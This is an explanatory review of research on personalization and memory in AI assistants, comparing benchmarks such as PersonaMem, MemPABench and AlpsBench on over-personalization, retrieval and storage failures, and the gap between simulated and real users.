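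Models write their answers or carry out tasks instead of choosing from prepared replies. (For social media recommendations, a formula scores how well they rank posts.) A judge rates qualities such as whether a reply uses the right amount of personal information. Where these checks are relevant, a reply also fails outright if it brings up a topic the user has rejected, reveals private information without a clear need, relies on an outdated preference, or tells the user what the model knows about them, as in "I know you like X".

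Five of the 27 tasks test for over-personalization. In one, the user asks a general question that needs no personal information. In another, the history contains a sensitive event, such as a divorce, a miscarriage or a job loss, and the assistant must answer an ordinary question without mentioning it. A third tests whether the assistant leaves out personal details where they would be awkward or where the user has ruled them out. The other two test whether it keeps returning to the same interest in conversation or in a social media feed.

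Claude Opus 4.8 got the best overall score, 53.7%, when it searched the user's files through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% with the full history in its input. The overall score is a weak measure of restraint because it also covers tasks such as predicting which post a user will like next, where every model did badly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 61% and 87% on the five restraint tasks.

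Memory had opposite effects on two of the models. In the table, "text memory" means notes the model wrote about the user while reading the history in order. Mem0 stores short dated facts and retrieves the ones closest to the request.

| Task | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, text memory | GPT-5.5, Mem0 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, text memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 85.2 | 77.9 | 74.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
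| Sensitive events | 64.2 | 63.1 | 58.4 | 38.0 | 60.2 |
| Unwelcome details | 78.5 | 73.2 | 76.4 | 59.7 | 70.7 |
| Repetition in chat | 96.3 | 90.3 | 81.3 | 91.7 | 98.2 |
| Repetition in the feed | 76.0 | 84.7 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 78.0 |

GPT-5.5 did worse on all five tasks with Mem0 than with the user's entire history, falling from 85.2 to 74.9 on general questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better on all five with a text memory than with the entire history. Its biggest gain was on sensitive events, from 38.0 to 60.2 (the paper's text gives the second figure as 63.3), and the share of its replies that leaked private information fell from 36.6% to 6.5%. The finding in *OP-Bench* that memory makes over-personalization worse therefore depends on the comparison, since Hu and colleagues compared memory with knowing nothing about the user.

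The paper suggests that GPT-5.5 treats notes as a profile that is safe to reuse, while Gemini reacts more strongly to sensitive events in their original form. To test this, the team added 40 of the original sensitive posts to the input alongside the text memory. Gemini's average over three restraint tasks fell by 5.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.5. Adding 40 ordinary posts barely changed either average.

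A second experiment fits the explanation less well. Removing the sensitive events from the full history raised Gemini's score by only 2.0 points, to about 61.5, still well below the 69.3 it scored with a text memory. GPT-5.5's score rose by 5.6 points. Something else about the full history, possibly its length, must also lower Gemini's score.

Gemini's own notes weren't unusually discreet either. When the models exchanged notes, GPT-5.5 showed less restraint with Gemini's, and Gemini showed more with GPT-5.5's. The difference therefore seems to come partly from how each model reads a memory, so a memory module that makes one model more discreet may not do the same for another.

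Some tasks also test whether an assistant can judge when to contact the user unprompted. When there was no reason to, Claude Opus 4.8 stayed silent 89.4% of the time and GPT-5.5 with the full history 47.2%. But when the history might call for a warning, such as when a user had bought a train ticket to the wrong airport, they scored 10.4% and 12.5%. *PersonaMem-v3* reports that Claude often stayed silent when it should have spoken. Its high score for silence may therefore reflect a general tendency to stay silent more than an ability to tell when a message is needed, and the benchmark has no paired measure like selectivity to separate the two.

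### Shared norms or the user's own wish

All of these tests need a rule for when personal information belongs in a reply, and researchers disagree about where the rule should come from. *BenchPreS* relies on shared norms. One reason is that a letter's recipient has some claim to a clear and serious message, even if the sender likes jokes. Another is that an assistant that sends messages automatically can't ask the user each time. People also seem to agree about the norms, since three annotators gave the same verdict on 94.3% of the preferences they considered.

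That agreement is partly a result of selection. The annotators had co-written the paper, and the team dropped ten of its original 49 tasks, including a message to an ex-partner about shared responsibilities, because people might reasonably disagree about them. It then removed the 5.7% of preferences on which the annotators disagreed. The benchmark therefore covers the cases where norms are clearest, and we can learn little from it about messages to friends and family, where a joke may be exactly what the user wants.

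One reason to follow the user's own wish is that people differ. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) concludes from studies with users that an assistant has to learn which direction each person prefers. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* acknowledges that no perfectly objective standard exists. *PersonaMem-v3* also accepts that users want different things, yet it fails any reply that includes "I know you like X". Some users find that phrase creepy, but others may want to know what the assistant is relying on so that they can correct it. RealPref's awareness scale rewards such mentions, so the phrase could raise a reply's score there even though PersonaMem-v3 would fail it.

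What a user wants can't always decide whether an assistant should use a remembered preference. Whether a diet works doesn't depend on whether the user likes it, even if many people would enjoy hearing that their favourite one does. And if the user is choosing a hot pot to share with a friend, it has to suit the friend too.

In many of the tests, the two standards conflict less than they seem to. Someone who tells an assistant to be funny is probably thinking of their own chats with it, and when they apply for a loan, they want the loan. A model that fills the application with jokes applies the stored preference literally without doing what the user wants. In such cases, the norm is useful mainly as evidence of what the user would want.

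The standards conflict when a user knowingly wants something unusual, such as a joke in the loan application because the loan officer is an old friend. A test could cover such cases by adapting the method of *PairPref*, keeping the request and situation fixed and changing only the user's stated wish. For example, one recently bereaved user might have asked the assistant never to mention the death, and another to keep it in mind when suggesting plans. If both then asked for ideas for a quiet holiday, the same reply could be considerate to one and hurtful to the other.

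## Does a score test the memory or the model that uses it?

Suppose the pizza lover with the gluten allergy asks what to have for dinner, and the assistant suggests a pepperoni pizza from the place on the corner. The reply is clearly wrong, but it fits at least four different failures:

| Failure | What the memory contains | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Never stored | "Likes pizza" | "Likes pizza" |
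| Stored wrongly | "Likes pizza", "Curious about gluten-free food" | Both notes |
| Not retrieved | "Likes pizza", "Allergic to gluten" | "Likes pizza" |
| Retrieved but ignored | "Likes pizza", "Allergic to gluten" | Both notes |

The second case could easily happen, because the user in PersonaMem mentions the change by saying they have started exploring gluten-free options. A developer who sees only the reply can't tell whether to fix the note-writing step, the search, or the reader model, which writes the reply from what the memory supplies.

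Retrieval can also fail by returning a vaguer version of the right information. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), Amara sends her childhood teacher a postcard only when she is in her hometown. When asked whether she would send one from a distant resort, the system retrieved a note that she writes "only during certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe". The memory contained enough information to recover the hometown condition, but the model did not receive that information.

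### Separating the failures

*EvalMem* (2026) runs three checks on each question. The first searches everything the memory system has stored and records whether the needed fact is missing, ambiguous or wrong. The second examines what the system's own search returned. The third gives the reader model the original passage, so the memory system can't have caused a wrong answer there.

Checking whether a memory contains a fact is hard because a search can miss facts that are stored. On LoCoMo, an ordinary search found only 70.2% of the facts in storage, so a tester relying on it would often have mistaken a retrieval failure for a storage failure. Searching with the original passage as well as the question raised that figure to 95.6%.

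Across seven memory systems, 22.1% of LoCoMo questions had a wrong answer with a retrieval fault, 7.7% had one with a storage fault, and 6.5% had one with an answering fault. One wrong answer can have several faults. The retrieval figure includes cases where the search returned the right passage but ranked it too low or buried it in irrelevant text. A stronger answering model might have got some of those right. The check on the answering model gives it a clean passage, so it would miss a model that overlooks an allergy only when the note arrives among a dozen others.

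Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, changed one part of the system at a time. They stored LoCoMo's conversations in three ways, searched each store in three ways, and used GPT-5-mini as the reader throughout:

| What is stored | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Both, re-ranked by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw passages | 59.2% | 77.9% | 81.1% |
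| Extracted facts | 49.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 62.7% | 70.1% | 73.3% |

Changing the search method moved accuracy by 11 to 28 points, while changing what was stored moved it by 8 to 13. (The ranges in the paper's text, 14 to 23 and 3 to 8, don't match its table.) Depending on the combination of search and storage, the model lacked the information it needed on 11% to 46% of questions, and had relevant information but still answered wrongly on only 4% to 8%.

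Yuan and colleagues didn't measure what was lost in writing the notes, so their figure for missing information includes facts that never reached the memory. But when the memory stored extracted facts, a better search alone cut that figure from 46% to 15%, which means most of the missing facts must have been in the memory.

These results come from questions that specify the information they need. When a request depends on a preference it doesn't mention, the failures can shift to the last stage, where the model uses the information it has been given. In PrefEval, a one-sentence reminder raised GPT-4o's score from 7% to 98%, although the preference was already in the model's input without it.

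Another control is to give different models the same evidence. Bao and colleagues did this with MEME, a benchmark of facts that change over time, by giving three models the original passages in order. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.5%, Qwen3.5-35B 70.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 85.5%. On questions where a change in one fact alters another, GPT-4o-mini scored 1.8% and DeepSeek 82.3%.

Whether retrieving selected passages works better than supplying the full history can depend on the model that reads them. On MEME, GPT-4o-mini scored 39.3% with a simple retrieval system and 29.3% with the full history, while DeepSeek scored 43.2% with retrieval and 63.2% with the full history. A team that tested only GPT-4o-mini would conclude that retrieval helps, although DeepSeek, the stronger model, did much better without it.

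### Full history, retrieved messages or notes

In the first PersonaMem study, Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with two kinds of memory on the 32,000-token histories. Plain retrieval supplied the five past messages closest in meaning to the question, while Mem0 extracted facts from the history and supplied the five closest. Both kinds of memory produced better results overall than the full history did, especially when the models had to recall facts or apply preferences to new situations.

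Plain retrieval beat Mem0 on most question types, even though Mem0 needs more computation. The comparison isn't quite even, because five whole messages probably contain more text than five extracted facts. The messages also keep details that the extracting model might have left out, such as why the user gave up Italian food.

Notes can do better when a model learns what to put in them. For PersonaMem-v2, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to read a history in eight chunks of up to 5,000 tokens and rewrite its notes after each one. The notes can't exceed 2,048 tokens, and the model answers from them alone:

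*M*ᵢ = *f*(*C*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ₋₁), and the answer is *f*(*M*₈, *q*),

where *C*ᵢ is a chunk, *M*ᵢ the notes after reading it, *q* the request, and *f* the same model at every step. A good final answer earns a reward for all the steps that led to it.

With these notes, the model scored 55.2% on multiple choice and 60.7% on written answers. The same 4B model, trained to read the full 32,000 tokens instead, scored 53.8% and 56.0%. On 5,000 items, the 1.4-point gap on multiple choice could be chance. The 4.7-point gap on written answers is too large to be chance, although another training run might change it.

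A likely reason 2,000 tokens of notes beat the history they came from is that some of the inference is done when the notes are written. An email cancelling a dinner of many seasonal courses can become "enjoys kaiseki", so the model answering the request doesn't have to infer the preference. The result can't be credited to the memory alone, because the same model learned both to write the notes and to use them. It also practised on questions from the same dataset, which may have taught it what kinds of questions the test tends to include. The notes save tokens only during answering, because the model still has to read the whole history once to write them.

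*PersonaMem-v3* compares the options with a much stronger reader, GPT-5.5. The text memory again consists of the model's own notes. In the last column, GPT-5.5 searches the user's files through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool:

| | Full history | Text memory | Mem0 | File search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 53.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 53.2% |
| Ordinary chatbot replies | 46.6% | 57.7% | 53.7% | 52.0% |
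| Tracking preference changes | 73.1% | 79.7% | 56.9% | 67.9% |
| Finding a vaguely remembered item | 48.8% | 6.2% | 25.7% | 55.6% |
| Tokens per query | 417,000 | 5,300 | 3,600 | 132,000 |

(The token count for file search leaves out the text that the searches returned.)

The overall scores are within five points of each other, but scores on single tasks differ by up to 49 points. A benchmark made mostly of ordinary requests would favour the text memory, while one about finding old posts would make it look useless. The short memories greatly reduced the input but hardly reduced the time per query, which was between 22 and 25 seconds for all three methods without file search.

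The questions about changing preferences come after a short-term interest, such as arranging to ship a car, has ended. With Mem0, 51.4% of replies still relied on the expired interest, compared with 25.7% with the text memory. A stored fact can be close in meaning to the request even when it is no longer true. A model that edits its notes as it reads can delete the note about shipping the car once the car has arrived.

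### What notes keep and lose

A model that compresses a history tends to keep broad, repeated information, such as lasting tastes and writing style. It often loses titles, captions, the order of events, and weak signs of dislike such as skipped posts. The pizza lover's notes would probably include the allergy, but might omit the name of the restaurant that served a good gluten-free base. If the name were missing and the user asked for "that place I liked in spring", even a model that used the notes perfectly couldn't answer from them.

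In *PersonaMem-v3*, each update to the text memory dropped or reworded about 14% of its lines. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, 83.1% of the points the model had recorded survived in substance to the end, though much less of the original wording did. Raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens increased the share of surviving points from 63.2% to 90.8%, but overall accuracy changed only modestly.

So forgetting details already in the notes explains little of the lost accuracy. Some details may never have been recorded, and the model reading the notes may have overlooked or misjudged others. Accuracy also stayed 7 to 10 points lower for information from the middle of the history, regardless of the size of the notes.

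A full history avoids the losses from compression but gives the model more text to search. With the full history, the model overlooked evidence in its input in 18% of failures. In 22% of the text memory's failures and 23% of Mem0's, the needed information was either not stored or not retrieved. A model better at reading its input could fix the first kind of failure but not the second.

### Simple retrieval against complex memory systems

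If notes lose information, storing the conversations unchanged may work better. In October 2026, Bao and colleagues tested this with RAW-RAG, a deliberately simple system in which no model writes notes, merges facts or deletes anything. It cuts the history into overlapping windows of 256 tokens and finds the 128 windows closest in meaning to the question. A second model then compares each of these windows with the question and picks the best 15 for the model that answers.

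RAW-RAG was tested in seven settings, which covered four benchmarks and several readers. In six of them, it beat every memory system it was compared with, leading the runner-up by 0.13 to 5.53 points. In the seventh, MemMachine, which also keeps the original conversations, beat it by 1.52 points.

None of the seven settings used PersonaMem-v2. On that benchmark, which Bao and colleagues report separately, RAW-RAG came third of seven:

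| System | Uses a profile of the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EverMemOS | Yes | 53.3% |
| MemOS | Yes | 50.7% |
| RAW-RAG | No | 49.6% |
| Mem0 | No | 43.9% |
| Zep | No | 43.4% |
| MemoryOS | Yes | 40.1% |
| MemU | Yes | 38.7% |

The test used 32,000-token histories and 5,000 multiple-choice questions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the reader. The team measured only RAW-RAG's score and took the others from published results. It didn't test whether the differences were significant. With this many questions, the 1.1-point gap between MemOS and RAW-RAG could be due to chance, but the 3.6-point gap between EverMemOS and RAW-RAG probably isn't.

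The two best systems and the two worst all have a profile, so having one isn't enough to score well when users never state their preferences. A profile seems like an advantage in that case because it can record what a passing remark implies.

Part of every score in the table may also come from the reader alone. All seven systems did best on questions set in conversations about general knowledge, scoring between 57% and 64%. Lu and colleagues' Qwen model did as well on such questions with no history. The comparison doesn't include GPT-4.1-mini's score without a memory, so it doesn't show how much each system added.

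To find out why simple retrieval did well elsewhere, Bao and colleagues split the scores on MEME into how often each system supplied enough evidence and how often its reader then answered correctly. RAW-RAG did well because it supplied enough evidence more often, for 76.4% of questions compared with 35.7% to 70.4% for the other systems. When the evidence was sufficient, its reader answered 73.8% correctly, which was middling compared with the others' 65.5% to 86.6%.

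The team also bypassed each system's search and used the answer key to pick the best material from everything that system had stored. All seven systems improved, but they still did worse than a reader given the original passages. With no limit on the amount of text, the gap ranged from 7.6 to 29.4 points. RAW-RAG fell short even though it had stored the original text, so lost information can't explain the whole gap. How the selected passages were put together probably matters too.

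### Learning, choosing and delivering

RAW-RAG gets its best results on tests whose questions usually resemble the passages that answer them. *Why Bother Me Again?* introduces MemPABench, a benchmark where this resemblance is rare. It tests preferences about how an assistant behaves, such as whether it should explain its reasoning or ask before sending a message.

The four simulated users are anonymized versions of characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the US version of *The Office*. Each has 14 preferences, with separate settings for work and personal life, and reveals them over 99 sessions by reacting to what the assistant does. Five of each user's settings change during those sessions.

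MemPABench divides the assistant's job into acquiring a preference from these reactions, selecting the right setting for a new task, and delivering a reply that follows it. Selection is easy to score because the assistant has to name a setting before it acts. An LLM judge then grades the reply from 1 to 5. Acquisition has no score of its own because each memory system stores information in a different format. The paper examines it only through individual cases.

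The team tested four reader models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the averages for selection, where guessing would score 45.2%:

| What the assistant has | Correct selections |
|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Plain retrieval | 49.9% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% |
| MemOS | 50.0% |
| A file of notes, always in the input | 59.2% |
| The correct setting | 99.0% |

The last row shows that the models nearly always chose correctly when told the preference, so the low scores in the rows above are mostly due to the memory. The three retrieval systems did no better than having no memory. An applicable preference appeared in only 7 of 334 sampled inputs for these systems, compared with 60 of 111 for the file of notes.

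The team inspected what the systems had stored in two cases, and the results suggest that storage wasn't the main problem. In one case, all four systems had stored a user's objection to an unprompted reminder. But the retrieval systems searched with the user's latest message and returned other material, such as the reminder itself, instead of the objection. A search for how the user likes to be treated might have found it. Both cases involve the same user, so they don't establish how often storage fails.

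The models also failed to use some preferences that were in their input. If they had chosen correctly 99% of the time when the file supplied an applicable preference, and 49.6% of the time otherwise, they would have scored about 76% instead of 59.2%. Some of the shortfall comes from applying a preference in the wrong setting. When a user wanted different things at work and at home, models with the file got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% with no memory. The file helped when a preference changed, raising the rate at which models chose correctly both before and after the change from 11.2% to 25.4%.

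A model can select the right setting and still fail to follow it in its reply. When the model had been told the preference and had selected it, only 60% of replies scored 4 or higher for five of the settings, including short replies and hidden reasoning, compared with 95% for the other 25 settings. In one case, a model chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

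## Do simulated users stand in for real ones?

MemPABench took its users from two sitcoms, while most other teams invent their users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalization from a major 2025 language-technology conference. Eighteen used synthetic users, and only two included a study with the system's real end users.

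### Why models write the histories

Privacy is the main obstacle to using real histories. People tell assistants about their health, families and worries, so the companies that hold these conversations can't simply publish them. Even a team with access may keep the originals out of its benchmark. For *We Are What We Remember* (2026), researchers summarized a month of real conversations between users and AI characters as personas and patterns of interaction. A model then wrote new dialogues without receiving the raw logs.

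Real histories also take time and money to collect. To test how an assistant handles a change of taste, researchers would have to recruit people and wait for their tastes to change, whereas GPT-4o could write ten years of events for a PersonaMem user in one go.

With a simulated user, the tester also has known preferences to check the assistant against, because the model generates them before it writes the conversations. A real user's preferences are harder to establish, since the tester has to infer them from the same messages that the assistant receives and may get them wrong.

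### How real users differ

Simulated users tend to write more than real ones. The synthetic messages in *MemArena* (2026) are about three times as long as real messages and, by design, about four times as likely to contain a question. Much of the difference in length comes from real people splitting a thought into several short messages. Counting each burst of messages as one reduces the length ratio to about 1.3.

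People also seldom tell an assistant to remember something. Users initiated 4.1% of the 2,050 entries from real ChatGPT memories in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), direct commands accounted for 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. ChatGPT saved the rest without being asked, which fits PersonaMem-v2's focus on everyday tasks. But these figures don't show that most disclosure is indirect, because someone who writes "I'm vegetarian, so what can I cook tonight?" states a preference plainly without asking ChatGPT to save it.

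Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in a customer-service test that normally uses a simulator. The 31 simulators they tested were more cooperative than these people. The simulators gave complete information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. This raised the agent's success rate. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The tasks didn't involve memory, but simulators that give complete information early could make a memory test easier too. For example, a simulated user might explain a gluten allergy in full when food first comes up, while a real user might just write "not pizza".

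Simulated users can also follow the facts when they should follow the views of the person they are playing. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated users on WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. After the assistant challenged a view the user had stated, 20.5% of the real users who replied pushed back, compared with 8.2% after it endorsed the view. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user in the same conversations, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It objected much more often when the assistant's position was wrong, even if the assistant was agreeing with the user. One real user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and repeated the argument after the assistant agreed. Luna, playing that user, explained why the argument fails. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to the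 real pattern.

Real users also changed the subject in 6% to 10% of their replies, while the simulators never did, possibly because of their instructions. Some real users left. A user who finds a mention of their divorce intrusive may close the app without saying why, and a scripted history is unlikely to include such an exit.

Preferences that people can't put into words are especially hard to simulate, because a simulated user's preferences start as text. In an early trial of a research assistant that Balepur and colleagues built, one participant said the profile it had inferred "captures exactly what I have in mind but haven't expressed". A fixed answer key can reward an assistant for inferring such a preference only if whoever wrote the key had already identified it.

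### One model family in several roles

PersonaMem-v2 uses GPT-5 models to write the histories, filter the items and grade the written answers. A mistaken idea of how people talk can therefore pass through every stage, and the grader may also favour replies in a familiar style.

Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour models from their own family. *CoEval* (2026) cites two studies in which judges gave related models higher scores, and it excludes judges from scoring their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with people's on answers from three models and found no family preference. The largest difference was 0.035 standard deviations, well within chance. Favouritism is also hard to distinguish from good judgement, because the answers from a judge's own family may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier attempts to separate the two using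 tasks with checkable answers.

Using another company's model as the judge would address only the grading. The histories would still reflect how one model portrays people.

### Tests built on real conversations

*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,500 real histories from WildChat, each 6 to 249 turns long. DeepSeek-V3.2 drafted a list of facts and preferences for each user, and people checked the lists. The benchmark tests whether a system can extract, update and retrieve this information and use it in a reply.

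These are the results for extraction and use with GPT-4.1-mini, alone and with four of the memory systems:

| | No memory system | EverMemOS | MemOS | A-Mem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User information found | 36% | 93% | 82% | 88% | 69% |
| Entries that match the answer key | 30% | 5% | 33% | 14% | 45% |
| Applies the user's attributes | 41% | 72% | 26% | 29% | 26% |
| Follows preferences | 50% | 79% | 49% | 54% | 41% |
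| Separates role-play from fact | 26% | 17% | 14% | 22% | 16% |
| Emotional fit in English (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 2.68 | 2.05 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that explicit memory improves recall but does not ensure better-aligned replies. Of the seven systems whose replies they tested, only EverMemOS applied users' attributes more often than the model did alone. All seven lowered the emotional score and made the model worse at separating role-play from fact, as when a professional who once played a student asks for résumé help.

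The memory systems probably did harm by supplying the wrong entries or too many of them. When the model received the correct memories from the answer key, its emotional score rose from 2.79 to 3.21. Only 5% of EverMemOS's entries matched the key, although some of the others may have been true details that the key left out.

Only some of the data in AlpsBench comes from real users. GPT-5.2 wrote the test requests and the new conversations in which users' information changes, so the benchmark can't show whether an assistant would adapt when a real user changes their mind. DeepSeek-V3.2 drafted the answer key and was also one of the models tested. It came first in extraction with 67.4%, just ahead of GPT-5.2 with 67.2%, and its role in drafting the key could easily explain such a small lead.

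*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed fewer people for longer. Ten users of an AI companion app agreed to release their conversations, which total 27,218 messages over periods of 36 to 120 days. A model reworded every message to protect the users' identities. Two of the ten account for 73% of the messages.

In a random sample of 1,169 user messages, only 3.4% depended on anything outside the current thread. Among all the messages the team found that did, the earliest message each one depended on was a median of 2,157 messages back. In PrefEval, by contrast, every request depends on something the user said earlier.

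This difference affects how researchers should measure the value of memory. Let *π* be the share of messages that need memory, *γ*₁ the average improvement on those messages when the model receives the recorded context, and *γ*₀ the average improvement on all other messages. The overall improvement is

Δ = *πγ*₁ + (1 − *π*)*γ*₀.

On a scale from 0 to 2, Behnam and colleagues measured *γ*₁ = 0.125 and *γ*₀ = 0.107 in the random sample. With *π* = 0.034, the first term is about 0.004 and the second about 0.104. This means 96% of the improvement came from messages that didn't need memory, where the recorded context helped by supplying the right recent messages. A team that looked only at the total would have credited nearly all of it to memory. Memory did help on 167 messages whose reference reply depended on earlier material, where the improvement was 0.455.

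Changing a label was also enough to make the models use earlier messages more. When the team labelled ten earlier messages "retrieved memories" instead of "earlier turns from this chat", the models drew on them 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when the user's message didn't call for it.

The 3.4% figure may be too low for chat assistants, because people mostly use a companion for greetings, jokes and accounts of their day rather than for advice or planning. The labelling method also begins by identifying what a message refers to. A request for a weekend plan in New Orleans doesn't refer to anything the user said earlier, so this method could miss the kind of case that PrefEval tests.

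Behnam and colleagues argue that nobody can observe which reply would have suited a person best. Researchers therefore substitute a written description for the person, an invented question for a moment when memory matters, and a model's verdict for the right answer. *RealCompanion* uses real people and real moments, but models still write the reference replies and grade the answers, and the ten users never said which replies they would have preferred.

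Other teams start from data other than chats. *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) uses participants' long-term records of daily life in several media, while *PersonaMem-v3* combines real people's social media activity to create new users.

### Asking the users themselves

Researchers can observe users' own verdicts, though these are imperfect. In March 2026, Balepur and colleagues reported a study of MyScholarQA, a research assistant that infers a user's profile from papers they have chosen, proposes ways to tailor a report, and writes it. The system did well with simulated users and an LLM judge. For instance, 97% of the statements in its profiles were consistent with the papers they cited.

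The team then interviewed 21 researchers for 90 minutes each while they used the system. The researchers liked 73% of its profile statements, proposals and tailored passages. Their complaints included nine common kinds of error that the automatic tests had missed. For example, some profile statements described all of a person's work in terms that were true of one paper, and some proposals would have narrowed a report too much.

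Balepur and colleagues next tested whether LLM judges could predict the users' complaints. They matched each disliked output with two that the same person had liked, so always answering "liked" would be right about two-thirds of the time. Four judges received the same material as the users, a definition of the error, and six examples, but none did significantly better than always answering "liked". The test could have missed a small advantage because it included only about 280 disliked outputs, spread over several kinds of error.

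The percentages probably don't carry over to chat. Complaints about technical terms or missing detail matter more in a research report than in a dinner suggestion. The researchers also inspected and edited their profiles, whereas a chat user usually sees only the reply. The tendency to overclaim is more likely to carry over, since an assistant overclaims in the same way when it infers a lasting taste for kaiseki from one cancelled dinner. A separate test is needed to find out whether judges can predict what chat users like.

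*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, provides one. Its 87 participants built profiles from their own ChatGPT accounts and compared pairs of replies to questions they had really asked. The same model wrote both replies, one with nine of the participant's memories and one without any. The researchers varied the instruction about using memories and kept 821 judgments:

| Use memories... | Preferred reply with memories | Preferred reply without | About the same |
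|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The average combines very different results for different models. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's replies with memories to its replies without them by 48.1% to 36.5%, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred the replies without memories by 59.5% to 30.7%.

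For each person, an LLM chose the 15 pairs out of 100 in which memory had changed the reply most. The study therefore left out most cases where memory made little difference, so these percentages don't show how often memory helps in normal use.

When people clearly preferred one of two replies, GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, picked the same one 58.1% of the time. Always choosing the reply without memories would have scored barely less, at 55.0%. With its verdicts from both orders of the replies combined, the judge chose the reply with memories in 67.2% of pairs, while people did so in 45.0%. A developer who relied on this judge would probably make an assistant use its memory more than people want.

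The researchers then trained a simple model on people's choices. The model weighs 12 features of the two replies, and it correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people outside its training data. People matched their own earlier choices at a similar rate. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they favoured the same reply in 68.0% of cases, or 73.9% where their first preference had been strong.

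But the model's largest weights were on headings and length, and the features unrelated to memory predicted 67.0% of choices by themselves. Someone who prefers the reply that mentions their allergy may therefore prefer it because it is better organised.

### What simulation can do that real logs can't

The best argument for simulation is that a tester can change one thing at a time. *HorizonBench* added a single sentence stating a user's new preference and measured how much it helped. *PairPref* keeps the request fixed and changes the situation, and *PersEvalBench* plants one error in an otherwise good reply. In a real log, a user's job, mood and requests may all change in the same week, and a tester can't rerun that week without the new job to see what difference it made.

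Real logs do allow some control. Behnam and colleagues replayed the same message with five different sets of earlier messages, one of which was empty. But they couldn't change what the user had said, or find out how the user would have reacted to a different reply.

The argument works well when the question is about the model. If a history says that a user dislikes jazz, a model that recommends the jazz venue Preservation Hall has made a mistake, whoever wrote the history. The argument is weaker when the result depends on the user's reaction, as in PERMA's test where a simulated user corrects the assistant until its answer fits. Huang's results show that even a controlled comparison can mislead in such cases, because challenging a view instead of endorsing it did not change how often GPT-6 Luna pushed back. But Huang also cites PRISM-X, an experiment in which people and their simulated twins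 showed similar effects. Given these mixed results, researchers need to check each simulator on the effect they want to measure.

A simulated user can still be better than no user. In their September 2025 study of ChatGPT and Gemini accounts, Wang and colleagues also gave the underlying models three substitutes for a real account: a random history from WildChat, the parts of a history most relevant to the question, and a written profile. On nine requests for recommendations, real accounts produced more varied answers than the models did without a user or with either kind of history. Written profiles tended to produce even more variety. Profiles can therefore change the answers by about the right amount, but this result doesn't show that they change them in the way a real person's history would.

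The choice of user can even affect a test of general knowledge. On 514 questions, one model's scores varied across ten simulated users by about as much as the 3.7 points between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. Wang and colleagues recommend adding simulated users to ordinary benchmarks, and released their answers from real accounts for other researchers to calibrate their simulations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) checks simulators more directly by training an assistant with each one and then letting people compare the assistants.
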